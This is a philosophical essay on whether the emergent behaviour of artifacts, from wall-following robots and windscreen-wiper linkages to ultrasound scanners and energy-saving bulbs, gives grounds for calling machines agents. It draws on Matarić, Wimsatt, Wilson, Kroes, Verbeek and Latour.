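# Emergent Properties of Artifacts and the Attribution of Agency to Machines

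## The argument from emergence to agency

Machines often do things that their designers did not foresee or specify. Some philosophers and engineers take this as a sign that a machine has some freedom, and as a reason to call it an agent. Others see only complexity, human ignorance or malfunction. The dispute is about the emergent properties of artifacts. Artifacts are things people make for a purpose, and they include speed bumps as well as language models. A property of a whole is emergent when it depends on the parts and how they fit together, but no part has it alone.

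A small wheeled robot is enough to illustrate the problem. Its designer gave it two rules, neither of which mentions walls: drift slightly to the right while moving, and turn a little to the left on touching something. When placed with a wall on its right, the robot drifts into the wall, turns away, and drifts back, and by repeating this it travels along the wall. In a corner it bumps into the next wall, turns left until it is clear, and carries on.

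Matarić's textbook *The Robotics Primer* (2007) describes a similar robot with whiskers for sensors. If the left whisker bends, the robot turns right; if the right one bends, it turns left; if both bend, it backs up and turns left; otherwise it keeps going. It too follows walls reliably, although someone might have written the same program only to keep it from hitting things. Engineers have also seen wall-following that they had not planned. UC Davis' *Robots That Act Like Rats* describes robots ringed with touch sensors and programmed to stay in contact with whatever they touched, as rats do. In a rectangular arena, the robots ran along the walls, favoured one wall over the others, and kept circling where the researchers might have expected them to stop in a corner. The researchers then rechecked their data on live rats and found that the rats had favoured one wall too.

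Wall-following is a property of a whole that includes both the robot and the wall. As Matarić points out, it would not happen in an empty field. It is also weakly emergent, meaning that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts, but we can derive it only by working through their interactions step by step. The steps fit into a sentence for the two-rule robot, but may fill a long simulation for a more complicated machine. A strongly emergent whole would have causal powers that do not follow, even in principle, from its parts and their laws. The robot's behaviour is no reason to believe in strong emergence, because the rules, the wheels and the wall explain all of it.

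Matarić reports that many roboticists call a behaviour emergent if an observer sees and describes it and an inspection of the controller shows that nobody wrote it in. Critics reply that this is just indirect programming, and that the word should be kept for behaviour that surprises the observer. Matarić objects that surprise wears off, so the same behaviour would be emergent only the first time someone saw it. She instead defines emergence by level of description, the set of variables used to describe a system. On her definition, emergent behaviour has a structure that is apparent at the observer's level and absent from the controller's. If she is right, a behaviour can be emergent even if its designer expected it, so showing that a behaviour is emergent is not enough to show that it is independent of the designer.

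### Four kinds of independence from the designer

People who say that emergence gives a machine "a degree of freedom" usually mean that what it does is in some way independent of those who made it. (In mechanics the phrase has a different and exact sense, one of the independent quantities that fix the state of a system, and on a flat floor the robot has three of those, two for position and one for heading, whether it follows walls or not.) The loose sense covers at least four claims:

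- **Unforeseen:** the designers did not predict the behaviour.
- **Unspecified:** no instruction or drawing of theirs describes it.
- **Unintended:** it was no part of what they wanted the machine to do.
- **Uncontrolled:** they cannot stop, correct or steer it once the machine is running.

*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) describes a machine with none of these, a hypothetical mail cart that follows a line on the floor of an office building. The engineer lays out the route, wants the cart to take it, knows that it will, and can move the line.

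The two-rule robot's behavior can be unspecified, unforeseen, unintended or uncontrolled without being the other three. If its engineer wanted a wall-follower and knew what the two rules would do, then nobody specified the wall-following, but she foresaw it, intended it, and can switch it off. Matarić grants that the wall-following in her own example need not surprise a designer who chose the rules cleverly. If a dog then lies down in the robot's path, the robot touches it and turns left. Nobody foresaw that turn, but the rules specify it, it is what they are for, and the engineer can still switch the robot off.

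Behaviour can be unintended even when the engineer expects it and can control it. Suppose she borrowed some code containing a line that sounds a beep at each contact. She has read the line, expects the beep and could delete it, but she has no purpose for it. By-products are a more familiar example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* notes that a maker may be well aware that the work will also produce waste, and still not intend the waste. An engineer can also lose control of behaviour she intended and expected. If she sends the robot down a long sealed pipe with no radio link, it still turns on contact as she programmed it to, but she can no longer call it back.

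Most interesting machines are independent of their designers in some respects but not in others. In addition to the mail cart, Ronald and Sipper imagine a robot that clears rubbish from office floors at night. Its engineer evolves its behaviour using a program that varies candidate controllers and keeps the better ones. The finished robot removes 72% of the rubbish it finds, and the client is ready to buy it. The engineer intended this result, but she can offer only partial descriptions and educated guesses about how the sensors, motors and control program produce the robot's odd trajectories. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because she expected the method to produce something that works, yet the result still puzzles her whenever she thinks hard about it. The cleaning is intended, while the way the robot does it is unspecified and largely unforeseen. Whether she can control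 the robot is a further question. Calling it "independent of its designer" without further qualification would obscure these distinctions.

### Causes, agents and moral agents

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Many things have effects without pursuing goals, such as ice that makes cars skid or a speed bump that makes them slow down. A moral agent is an agent that others can hold responsible for what it does. Not every agent is a moral agent, since a dog chasing a ball pursues a goal, but if it breaks a vase, hardly anyone would hold it responsible in the way they would a person.

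The use of "agent" varies a good deal between fields. Matarić defines a robot as an autonomous system that senses the physical world and acts on it "to achieve some goals", and one of her examples of a goal is "Don't get stuck". By that standard, a wall-following robot is an agent almost by definition. Philosophers who argue about machine agency want to know whether such descriptions are literally true. Kroes and Verbeek (2014), in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, similarly distinguish depicting technology as an agent in a story from attributing moral agency to it in a literal sense.

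### The argument and its opposite

The case for agency that starts from emergence has four premises.

1. Artifacts have emergent properties, and some of these are behaviours.
2. Nobody can trace these behaviours fully to the designers.
3. What nobody can trace to the designers belongs to the artifact.
4. An artifact with behaviour of its own is, to that extent, an agent.

The conclusion is that artifacts are agents to the extent that their behaviour is emergent, which makes agency a matter of degree. A defender can say that the mail cart has no agency, the wall-follower has a little, and the evolved cleaner has rather more.

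Premise 1 depends on how parts, assembled in the right way, together come to have properties that none has separately. The robot example already makes the premise plausible for weak emergence. Whether any artifact is strongly emergent is a separate question, and a defender of the argument may or may not need strong emergence.

Several mechanisms bear on premise 2, the claim about tracing, and each involves a different way of failing to trace a behaviour to a designer. Behaviour is unforeseen when designers fail to predict what they build, effects are unintended when users find purposes for a thing that its makers never had, and behaviour is unspecified when learning or artificial evolution fills in what nobody wrote. A defender has to say which of these the argument relies on and use it consistently. The defender also needs a way to measure independence, or at least to rank machines by it,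 because the argument includes the words "to that extent".

Under premise 3, whatever cannot be attributed to the designers is attributed to the artifact, but there are other candidates. Wall-following depends partly on the wall, and when a user gives an old tool a new purpose, the novelty may come from the user. Learning bears on this premise as well as on the tracing, since the change takes place inside the machine, though the data that drive it usually come from outside. Determinism matters too, because if the rules and the surroundings fix every turn the robot makes, the sense in which a turn is the robot's own needs explaining. If a harmful behaviour really does not belong to the designers, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable.

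Premise 4 treats independent behaviour as sufficient for some agency. A theory of agency might also require goals, real choices between alternatives, or the criteria that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 for agents without minds, and any further requirement bears on the premise.

The opposite argument begins with the same machines and needs only three premises.

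1. To act is to do something for the sake of a goal.
2. Emergent behaviour, in the cases that people cite, is behaviour that nobody meant.
3. What happens without anybody's meaning it is an accident, a by-product or a malfunction.

Emergent behaviour would then be a reason to see a machine's behaviour as accident rather than action. Ordinary engineering lends this some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that malfunction can be defined only as a mismatch between what a component does and what somebody intended it to do. An engineer who finds such a mismatch tries to fix it, and does not normally think that the component has started to act on its own.

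Matarić points out that simple rules for avoiding obstacles, of the kind that produce wall-following, can also trap a robot in a corner, where it swings back and forth. Nobody explicitly programmed either behaviour. Whether the swinging is a bug or a feature depends, she says, on the observer and the observer's goals. An opponent of machine agency can argue that people tend to say the robot is *doing* something when the result is useful, and that something has *gone wrong* with it when the result is a nuisance, though the rules are the same in both cases. A defender must either accept that the swinging is as much the robot's own behaviour as the wall-following is, or explain what the wall-following has that the swinging lacks.

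The defender can fairly ask in return who is included in the "nobody" of the second premise. If it covers only the designers and users, the premise is often true, but a behaviour that none of them meant might still serve a goal of the machine's. If it also covers the machine, the premise assumes that the machine has no goals, which is the point in dispute. Both sides can agree that the designer's intention is missing, but they disagree about whether anything in the machine could take its place.

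### Where the dispute arose

The idea of a creation escaping its maker's control is old. Kroes and Verbeek recall the Golem, a human creation that starts to lead a life of its own and then takes the blame for the harm. They find it odd that such stories tend to praise people for using technology wisely when it turns out well, but portray the technology as an uncontrollable demon when it turns out badly.

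In modern philosophy of technology, the question of whether artifacts have agency grew out of a dispute over whether they are neutral. On the instrumental view, engineers supply means, the ends come from elsewhere, and an artifact is a neutral tool for good or bad use. Mitcham (2014), in *Agency in Humans and in Artifacts*, sorts the reactions to this view into three waves. Alvin Weinberg and Langdon Winner argued that artifacts can extend human political agency. Bruno Latour went much further and described networks in which humans and artifacts are equals. Albert Borgmann, and later Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, used the earlier work to reaffirm human ethical agency, now in interaction with "agent-like" artifacts. Latour's position depends on a very broad definition of an agent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia explains as anything that makes a difference to a system. By this definition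 a speed bump counts as an agent, whether or not it has emergent properties. Peter-Paul Verbeek agreed that artifacts shape what people do, but rejected the full symmetry between people and things. Kroes and Verbeek report that traditional ethics considers it a category mistake to call a speed bump morally good or a gun morally bad, because only agents and their acts can be judged morally.

Emergence entered the argument through artificial life, the attempt to produce lifelike behaviour in software and robots, where "agent" was an everyday word for the machine itself. Steels (1994), in *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence*, described a discipline that studies how the behaviour of agents emerges and becomes intelligent, and in which success means that physical agents can keep themselves going in a changing environment. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence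 in Artificial Life* (1999), found that researchers had reported many cases of emergence but still disagreed about what the term meant, and they proposed a test with three conditions. The first is that a designer describes local interactions between components in one language, and the second is that an observer who fully knows the design describes the global behaviour in another. The third is that the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

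This brings back the surprise that Matarić later tried to remove. Ronald and Sipper knew that people are easily surprised, so they suggested asking how long the surprise lasts, meaning how hard the observer has to work to get from one description to the other. The two-rule robot does poorly by that measure, because the surprise ends as soon as someone explains the drift and the turn. The engineer of the evolved cleaner may never stop being surprised by it.

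## How an assembled machine gets properties its parts lack

A car's windscreen wiper is a good example of what assembly adds to a set of parts because nothing about it is surprising. In a simple wiper, a motor turns a short bar, the crank, in full circles. A longer bar connects the free end of the crank to a third bar, which swings on its own pivot and moves the blade. The car body acts as a fourth bar because it holds the motor shaft and that pivot a fixed distance apart, so engineers call the arrangement a four-bar linkage. If the crank is 6 cm long, the connecting bar 30 cm and the swinging bar 10 cm, with 30 cm between the shaft and the pivot, the blade sweeps back and forth through about 75 degrees while the motor turns steadily.

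Anyone with school trigonometry can work out the 75 degrees. The blade reaches the end of its swing when the crank and the connecting bar lie in a straight line, either stretched out or folded over each other. The far end of the connecting bar is then d = 30 + 6 = 36 cm or d = 30 − 6 = 24 cm from the motor shaft. If θ is the angle between the swinging bar and the line from its pivot to the shaft, then

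cos θ = (30² + 10² − d²) / (2 × 30 × 10),

which gives about 119.6 degrees in one case and 45.0 in the other. The sweep is the difference between them. No bar has it alone, so it is an emergent property. It is not weakly emergent, though, because a line of algebra replaces the step-by-step derivation.

### Four tests for a mere sum

The philosopher William Wimsatt treats emergence as a failure of aggregativity. In *Aggregativity* (first printed in 1997), Wimsatt (2022) calls a property aggregative if the whole is "nothing more than the sum of its parts". Such a property has to meet four conditions. Rearranging the parts or replacing them with equivalent ones leaves it unchanged. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount. It survives taking the system apart and putting it back together in another way. It is also linear, meaning that the contributions of the parts add up and no part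 increases or reduces another's contribution.

The weight of the linkage passes all four, and its function, which is to sweep the blade across the glass, fails all four. Take swapping. If a mechanic exchanges the 6 cm bar and the 10 cm bar, the linkage weighs what it did before, but the motor now drives the longer of the two, which cannot go all the way round, and so it jams partway through its first turn. (Replacing a bar with an exact copy does no harm to either property, which is why spare parts are worth making.)

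Changing the size of the system means adding or removing parts. If the mechanic takes off a connecting bar that weighs 200 grams, the linkage becomes 200 grams lighter, but it loses all of its sweep rather than a quarter of it, because the crank spins freely and the blade hangs loose. Pinning an extra bar diagonally across the linkage would add a few grams and stop it from moving.

However the bars are divided after the linkage is taken apart, their weights add up to the same total, but no division gives each half a share of the 75 degrees. The same four bars, pinned in the same order, also make a different mechanism if a different bar is held still. If the 6 cm bar is fixed, both bars pivoted on it can turn in full circles, but if the 10 cm bar is fixed, neither of its neighbours can.

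The machine's sweep fails the test of linearity because it does not increase in proportion to the crank's length. A 4 cm crank gives a sweep of about 48 degrees, an 8 cm crank gives about 107 degrees, which is more than double, and a 12 cm crank cannot complete a turn. The crank's mass does increase in proportion to its length, since each additional 4 cm of steel adds the same number of grams.

Few properties add up as reliably as weight. Volume appears additive when the parts are steel bars, but half a litre of water mixed with half a litre of alcohol makes noticeably less than a litre. In a later paper, Wimsatt warns that "we are easily fooled" about aggregativity, because approximations make properties look more aggregative than they are, and because people who find aggregativity under one way of dividing a system wrongly assume that it holds under others.

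Emergence in this sense is therefore very common and not mysterious. Wimsatt notes that most philosophical accounts make emergence incompatible with reduction, whereas most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, even when they can explain it completely. The wiper's sweep, for example, is emergent in the scientists' sense, although one equation explains it. The first premise of the argument for machine agency, that artifacts have emergent properties, is true in this sense. But wipers, scissors and door hinges satisfy it as well as robots do, so it does little to distinguish the machines that people are tempted to call agents.

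### What the joints take away

The geometry shows that the linkage does something its bars do not. Counting the ways it can move shows how it comes to do so. A loose bar lying on a table has three mechanical degrees of freedom, like the robot on its flat floor. A pin joining two bars forces a point on one to stay at a point on the other. That removes two degrees of freedom and leaves the bars free only to turn against each other. For a flat mechanism with n links, one of them fixed, and j pin joints, the number of ways it can still move (its mobility, M) is

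M = 3(n − 1) − 2j.

The linkage has four links, counting the fixed one, and four joints, so M = 3 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 1. Three loose bars can move in nine independent ways between them, and the pins remove eight, leaving only the motion that sweeps the blade. Once the mechanic has chosen between the two ways of closing the loop, the angle of the crank determines the position of every other bar.

Changing the number of bars changes how the assembly can move. Three bars joined in a triangle have M = 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0, so the triangle is rigid, and builders use it to hold up roofs. Five bars in a loop have M = 2, so a single motor could not control the whole mechanism, and the remaining motion would depend on forces such as wind and gravity. The formula counts only links and joints, so it can give the wrong answer when the bars have special lengths. A parallelogram with a third crank, equal and parallel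 to the other two, has five links and six joints, so the formula gives M = 0, which would mean that the mechanism is locked. It still moves, because the extra crank imposes a constraint that the other bars already impose, but it locks if that crank is slightly too long.

In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, the philosopher Jessica Wilson (2024) bases one form of emergence on this kind of subtraction. She requires an emergent thing to depend, at each moment, on the matter that composes it, but also to be to some degree distinct from that matter and have effects in a distinctive way. She argues that there are only two ways to meet both requirements. A feature is Strongly emergent if it has at least one power, or way of contributing to effects, that the underlying configuration of parts lacks. It is Weakly emergent if it has some of that configuration's powers but not all of them. The capital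 letter marks her sense of Weak emergence, which does not depend on whether anyone has to derive the behaviour step by step.

Wilson uses the example of her thirst to show how having fewer powers could make something distinct. Her thirst would have made her reach for the same drink even if a different physical state had underlain it, so the reaching does not depend on every physical detail. Similarly, the wiper would sweep through the same 75 degrees if its bars were aluminium and of the same lengths. The steel bars can also attract a magnet, but the sweeping does not depend on that.

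Degrees of freedom provide one way to make this precise. Wilson (2021), quoted in Emery's *Metaphysical Emergence within Physics* (2024), defines a thing as Weakly emergent if at least one of its states takes "strictly fewer degrees of freedom" to specify than the corresponding state of the things that compose it. Only quantities that matter to its law-governed behaviour count. In one of Wilson's examples, the electric field of a set of free charged particles depends on all of them, but the field of a spherical conductor depends only on the charges on its surface. In another, the behaviour of an ordinary object does not depend on the spins of its quantum parts.

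The linkage shows how constraints do this, though it is not quite clear that the drop from nine degrees of freedom to one meets Wilson's definition. The bars have nine only when they are loose. Once pinned, they too have only one as a group, and Wilson says the comparison should be with a feature of the whole configuration rather than its individual components. However, her conductor example does compare the conductor with *free* particles. The safest reading compares the linkage with its atoms. Specifying the state of every atom in the three bars takes an astronomical number of quantities, almost none of which matter to where the blade is. On either reading, the constraints must themselves be physical, a condition that Wilson accepts and steel pins meet.

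Assembly constrains the parts. No pin can raise M above the loose bars' 3(n − 1), and a linkage that regains some of its lost freedom has usually developed a fault, such as a worn pin that lets the blade rattle. A machine therefore has less freedom than its parts in the exact sense of "degree of freedom", so that sense does not support the loose one. Defenders of the loose sense can reply that constraint makes a more interesting freedom possible. A skeleton has far fewer mechanical degrees of freedom than a heap of bones, but only the skeleton can walk. That seems right, but the freedom to walk is then of another kind and needs its own argument. Strong emergence would at least give the machine additional causal powers as a whole, but Wilson finds little present support for it in complex systems without minds.

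### Objections to counting degrees of freedom

Wilson reports that Margaret Morrison and Maurice Lamb object that complex systems have more degrees of freedom than their parts, not fewer, because new quantities called order parameters appear near critical points. One example is the overall magnetisation of a piece of iron, which is zero while the iron is hot and takes on a value when the iron cools past a certain temperature. Wilson answers that such systems also lose degrees of freedom, since very different materials behave alike near their critical points and most of the microscopic detail no longer matters. Another reply is that the order parameter, though new, is hardly an independent quantity, because we can calculate the iron's magnetisation if we know the state of every atomic magnet in it.

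Quantum mechanics provides a better counterexample. Emery describes two entangled particles that each have an even chance of being spin up or spin down, but always have opposite spins. Describing each particle separately would leave out this correlation, so on some interpretations specifying the pair takes more degrees of freedom than specifying its members. She suggests that this could be Strong emergence based on degrees of freedom. The claim that assembly constrains parts should therefore be limited to mechanisms like the wiper. A quantum computer is an artifact that depends on entanglement, though its engineers create it on purpose.

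Emery also asks when a degree of freedom has really been eliminated. The laws governing a coffee mug's particles allow it to rise off the table and float round the room, though this is extremely unlikely. The particles' exact positions are therefore very unlikely to affect the mug's behaviour, but they could, whereas the charges inside Wilson's conductor make no difference at all. Emery observes that if being very unlikely to matter is enough to eliminate a degree of freedom, Weak emergence comes in degrees, and a school bus might be more emergent than a mug because stray particles are even less likely to move it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rank machines' agency by how emergent they are, because the ranking would favour large, heavy objects.

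Other critics doubt that the count describes the machine itself, and suggest that it may only show how much detail people can leave out. Wilson admits that she has not ruled this out, but argues that the burden of proof lies with the sceptics, since tables and trees seem to be things in their own right. Her answer will satisfy people who already share that starting point. The dispute makes little difference to the wiper's independence from its designer, because a convenient summary of the bars gives the wiper no more freedom than the bars have.

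A more relevant limitation for artifacts is that the definition covers only law-governed behaviour, as Emery notes. The laws of mechanics determine how the blade moves, but not that its function is to clear rain. Wilson treats functions separately, arguing that artifacts are at least Weakly emergent because their functional roles allow for changes of material. A table, for example, can survive the replacement of some of its wood.

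### Are functions emergent?

In the abstract of a talk, which appears in the Konrad Lorenz Institute's *Comparative Philosophy of Technical Artifacts and Biological Organisms* (2006), the philosopher of technology Peter Kroes asks whether, and in what sense, the functions of stand-alone artifacts even simpler than wipers, such as household utensils, are emergent. He developed the talk in *Technical artifacts, engineering practice, and emergence* (Kroes 2009). He chose simple cases to clarify a concept that engineers were using in several confusing ways. For engineers, he says, the difficulty with emergence is mainly practical. They want to control it because it can do harm, as when a power grid blacks out, or good, as when a complex system adapts to changes around it.

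Kroes is concerned with threats to the "control paradigm" of traditional engineering, the idea that engineers can fully control a system's behaviour, under the conditions laid down in the design specifications, by controlling the behaviour of its parts. He lists three: emergent causal powers, features that do not fit the division of a machine into parts with functions of their own, and features that nobody expected or could predict. *In search of conceptual bridges* (Saborido, Mossio and Ruiz-Mirazo, 2010) likewise describes Kroes's chapter as discussing whether emergence applies to simple devices and how far that would challenge the control paradigm.

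The abstract leaves open whether a corkscrew's function is emergent, but Kroes does take a position on control. He argues that weak forms of *epistemic* emergence, the kind that concerns what people can know or derive, do not threaten the paradigm. One possible reason is that people can control a whole by changing its parts, even if they can't derive the properties of the whole from those of the parts. For example, a violin maker who cannot calculate an instrument's tone from the properties of the wood may still be able to get the tone she wants repeatedly by thinning the plates.

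Kroes characterises emergent features as novel, qualitatively different from the features of the parts, and irreducible to those features and the relations between the parts. Functions that engineers design deliberately can still be novel, because novelty is relative to the parts and not to anyone's expectations. Irreducibility is a harder condition to meet. The wiper's sweep reduces to the lengths of the bars and how they are joined, so it is emergent for Wimsatt but not for Kroes. The wiper's function, in the full sense of what it is for, does not reduce in this way because it also depends on people.

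Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, hold that technical artifacts have a dual nature, because a function rests partly on a physical structure and partly on a context of intentional human action. In their example, a stick that casts a shadow becomes a sundial only when people use it to order events or to compare lengths of time. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had argued that a sundial needs a sunny climate, but they reply that sunshine does not turn the stick into a sundial. They add that we may attribute functions to artifacts but not goals, which belong to the people who use artifacts as means.

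If functions are emergent in Kroes's sense, it is because something outside the artifact helps to constitute them. One could include the people in the whole, much as a wall-follower's behaviour belongs to the robot and the wall together. For large systems, Kroes and colleagues propose to count as part of an engineering system anything that it needs for its intended function and that someone could design, so civil aviation includes pilots and legal institutions as well as aeroplanes. But a property that depends on what people intend is a poor candidate for making an artifact independent of people, although it may depend more on users than on designers. Wilson similarly thinks the best case for Strong emergence in artifacts comes from the role of minds in specifying and constituting their functions, and that this case succeeds or fails with the case for Strong emergence in minds.

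### Emergence by design

Gal (2025) argues in *Design's Ontology* that designers often cannot plan the emergent properties of the objects they design. She cites the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek, who define emergent properties as ones that are not evident in the components but show up when someone combines them, and say they might also be called "surprises". One of their examples is the Millennium Bridge in London. Its designers had to close it a few days after it opened because pedestrians fell into step when it swayed, which made it sway more.

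The definition combines two ideas, that a property is not evident in the individual parts and that it is surprising. The wiper's sweep fits only the first, since it appears only when the bars are together but surprises no one. Gal also reports the stricter usage of C. D. Broad, who in 1925 reserved "emergent" for behaviour of a whole that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts. Broad's opponents, the mechanists, liked to use the clock as their model because its movement follows from its springs and gears. Neither the clock nor the wiper has emergent behaviour in Broad's sense.

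A defender of machine agency can choose either of these usages, but neither is enough for the argument. If emergent properties are surprising or underivable by definition, the defender has to show case by case that a machine has any. Showing that the whole does what no part does would not establish this. If emergence means only dependence on organisation, nearly every machine has it, including machines whose designers understood exactly how they would work.

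Engineers often start from the emergent property and work back to the parts. Suppose a carmaker wants a sweep of 90 degrees instead of 75. The engineer solves the equation for the crank's length, keeping the other three lengths fixed, and finds that 7 cm gives just under 90 degrees. She foresaw and intended this sweep before any part was made, and she can change it by using a different crank. By Wimsatt's tests the sweep is as emergent as it was at 75 degrees, but it is in no way independent of her. Anyone who argues that a machine is independent of its designers therefore needs evidence besides emergence, such as a behaviour they failed to predict or a use they never had in mind.

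## How use produces effects that designers did not intend

People often use artifacts in ways that no designer intended. The first cars went at only 15 km/h, and Verbeek (2008), in *Morality in Design*, recalls that people drove them mainly for sport and for their health, because they thought the "thin air" at that speed was good for people with lung disease. Cars took on their present role in work and leisure only after people came to see them as a way to travel long distances.

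Artifacts can also have unintended effects when people use them exactly as planned. The makers of mobile phones wanted to let people call each other from anywhere. According to Verbeek, young people then began to make fewer appointments, since friends who can always call each other have less need to fix a time and place in advance. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, and the makers surely did not intend the change. A revolving door keeps out cold air, as its designer wanted, but it also keeps out people in wheelchairs, which the designer could easily have foreseen.

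Verbeek uses the term "technological mediation" for the way the artifacts people use shape what they perceive, decide and do. Some mediation mainly affects behaviour. For example, Dutch supermarkets put coin locks on their trolleys so that customers will return them, and some trolleys have wheels that lock when someone pushes them out of the permitted area. Other mediation affects how people interpret the world, and Verbeek's main example is obstetric ultrasound.

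### How a scan turns parents into decision-makers

An ultrasound scan shows the fetus on a screen without the woman's body around it. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) adds that the fetus looks as big as a newborn and seems to float freely. Verbeek thinks this leads people to see the fetus as a separate being that they can make decisions about apart from the woman carrying it.

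The scan also lets doctors compare the fetus with medical norms. They can see defects of the neural tube, from which the brain and spinal cord develop, and measure the fold at the back of the neck, whose thickness indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The fetus becomes a possible patient, and a congenital disorder becomes something the parents could have prevented, at least where abortion is available. Parents who would once have waited for the birth now have to decide whether to have the scan and what to do about a bad result. In his chapter of the collection he edited with Kroes, Verbeek mentions "wrongful life" cases, in which children sue their parents or doctors because they were born.

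He says the scanner may encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' bond with the child they have seen, but he does not claim that it determines what they choose. He also says that nobody explicitly wanted parents to be in this position, and that the developers of ultrasound did not even have medical diagnosis explicitly in mind.

That makes the effect unintended, but some people may have foreseen it. An obstetrician who buys a scanner to measure neck folds will almost certainly see that some parents will face a choice. A doctor can still switch off the scanner at any time, but the medical practice around it, with its hospitals, laws and expectations, has got beyond anyone's control, and nobody can easily return parents to having no choice to make.

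### Light bulbs that use more electricity

Verbeek says that energy-saving bulbs increased energy consumption, the opposite of what was intended, because people put them in places they had previously left dark, such as gardens and the fronts of houses. Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, two of his critics in Kroes and Verbeek, say that people also left their lights on for longer.

The claim is a strong one, because a household would have to use five times as much light to cancel out the saving. A 60-watt bulb that burns for four hours uses 240 watt-hours, and a 12-watt replacement uses 48. To get back to 240, the household must light four additional 12-watt bulbs for the same four hours, or leave the one bulb on for twenty hours. Any smaller increase only reduces the saving. Verbeek cites two Dutch works from the 1990s in support, but he describes the result both as an increase in consumption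 and as a cancelling out of the saving, which are different claims. Either result would make the bulb a good example of an unintended effect, since its makers wanted neither.

The bulbs are a worse example of an unforeseeable effect. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because cheaper power would find more uses. Someone who had read Jevons could have warned the bulb makers. Arzroomchilar and Novotný make the related point that people could have foreseen the danger and taken precautions, whereas the bulbs could not.

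### Latour's speed bump and gunman

Verbeek took much of this approach from Bruno Latour, who with Madeleine Akrich used the word "script" for the behaviour that an artifact prescribes. The script of a speed bump is "slow down before reaching me". Latour would say that a town that lays a speed bump, rather than stationing a policeman in the road, delegates the policeman's job to the bump. FutureLearn's course text on Latour explains that the bump also changes the driver's goal. A driver who had no wish to slow down for pedestrians' safety slows down to protect the car's suspension.

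Latour used seat belts to ask where morality is located. Suppose one driver buckles up out of habit, while another has a car that will not start until the belt is fastened. In both cases, a policeman would see a driver and a car that together obey the law. Latour concluded that people and things form a network, and that the network is what acts.

Latour accepts neither the claim of American opponents of free access to guns that guns kill people nor the National Rifle Association's reply that people kill people. In Arzroomchilar and Novotný's summary of his example, a man wants revenge, and a gun is for shooting, though not for shooting anyone in particular. The two combine into a new "program of action", killing, which belongs to neither alone. This is most convincing if the man would have settled for a punch had he been unarmed. If he meant to kill from the start, the gun gave him an easier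 way to do it but did not change his goal.

Latour's examples of the bump and the gun support the claim that artifacts direct people's behaviour, but neither shows much independence from a designer. Engineers meant the bump to slow cars, and they can dig it up again. The gun fires when someone pulls the trigger, as its maker built it to do. Verbeek needs the scanner, the phone and the bulb to support the claim that artifacts direct behaviour in ways their designers did not intend.

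### From mediation to shared agency

Verbeek puts the two claims together in an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. A moral agent needs at least intentionality and some degree of freedom.
2. Artifacts direct what people do and how they see the world. Since the Latin *intendere* means "to direct", artifacts have intentionality of a kind.
3. This directing role does not reduce entirely to the intentions of designers and users, so the artifacts do not merely borrow their intentionality from people.
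4. Artifacts can direct anything only in relation to people, so intentionality is spread over people and things together.
5. Freedom is the ability to relate to what determines you, and artifacts help to create the situations in which people do this. Freedom is therefore spread over people and things as well.

Verbeek attributes moral agency to combinations of people and artifacts. In a shooting, for example, he locates it in the gun and the shooter together.

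Verbeek uses "degree of freedom" in step 1 to mean that people can be accountable for what they do without being completely autonomous, not that a phone might have more freedom than a hammer. He asks whether artifacts have freedom and answers "Obviously not", because freedom requires a mind. After redefining freedom in step 5, he repeats that it cannot be attributed to artifacts, even under the new definition. He also says that artifacts cannot do anything deliberately and that, strictly speaking, technological intentionality does not exist, only the intentionality of people and things in combination. Readers may miss this because later in the same essay he lists "the agency of the artifact" alongside that of the user and the designer.

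In 2014 Verbeek complained that critics too often misread the claim that technologies are involved in moral agency as the claim that technologies are themselves moral agents. At least once a month, he wrote, someone asked him whether he really thought we should blame cars for traffic accidents. He answered that neither things nor humans have moral agency by themselves. Unlike Latour, he keeps the distinction between people and things and rejects only the idea that they belong to separate realms.

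Step 3 relies on unintended effects, but it proves less than it seems to. In a traffic jam, every driver intends to get home and none intends the jam, so the jam does not reduce to anyone's intentions. Yet it consists only of people driving their cars, and it gives us no reason to look for a further source of intentionality in the cars. The decline of appointments among young people looks much the same, since people made each phone call intentionally without meaning to change youth culture. Many people's intentional acts can add up to an effect that none of them had in mind.

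### Binoculars, brain implants and blame

Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that Verbeek confuses a condition of an act with the agent who performs it. In their example, binoculars partly shape a person's experience of a landscape, but only the person is looking. Artifacts likewise extend what people can do and be responsible for, while the agency remains with the people.

Verbeek can reply that he has already granted that people and things play different parts. Arzroomchilar and Novotný reject this reply in a footnote, arguing that his theory gives him no way to distinguish the two kinds of agency. I think that is too strong, because his statement that only beings with minds can be free distinguishes them well enough. But if the mind makes the difference, it is hard to see what the artifact contributes to the freedom of the pair apart from the conditions under which the person exercises it,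 which was the original objection.

Verbeek also discusses harder cases than binoculars. Doctors can ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease with an electrode deep in the brain. Verbeek recounts a report in a Dutch medical journal about a patient whose condition improved markedly with this treatment but who became uninhibited. He had affairs, spent too much money and was not really aware of the change until his doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. With the device off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it on and be protected from himself. Verbeek says that intentions like this patient's come from a hybrid, half human and half technology.

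That is much more plausible than saying that binoculars help to look, because the current changed what the man wanted. But the current had no wants of its own, and when the man had to choose between two ways of living, he did so with the device off. If freedom is the ability to relate to what determines you, he seems to have had more of it then.

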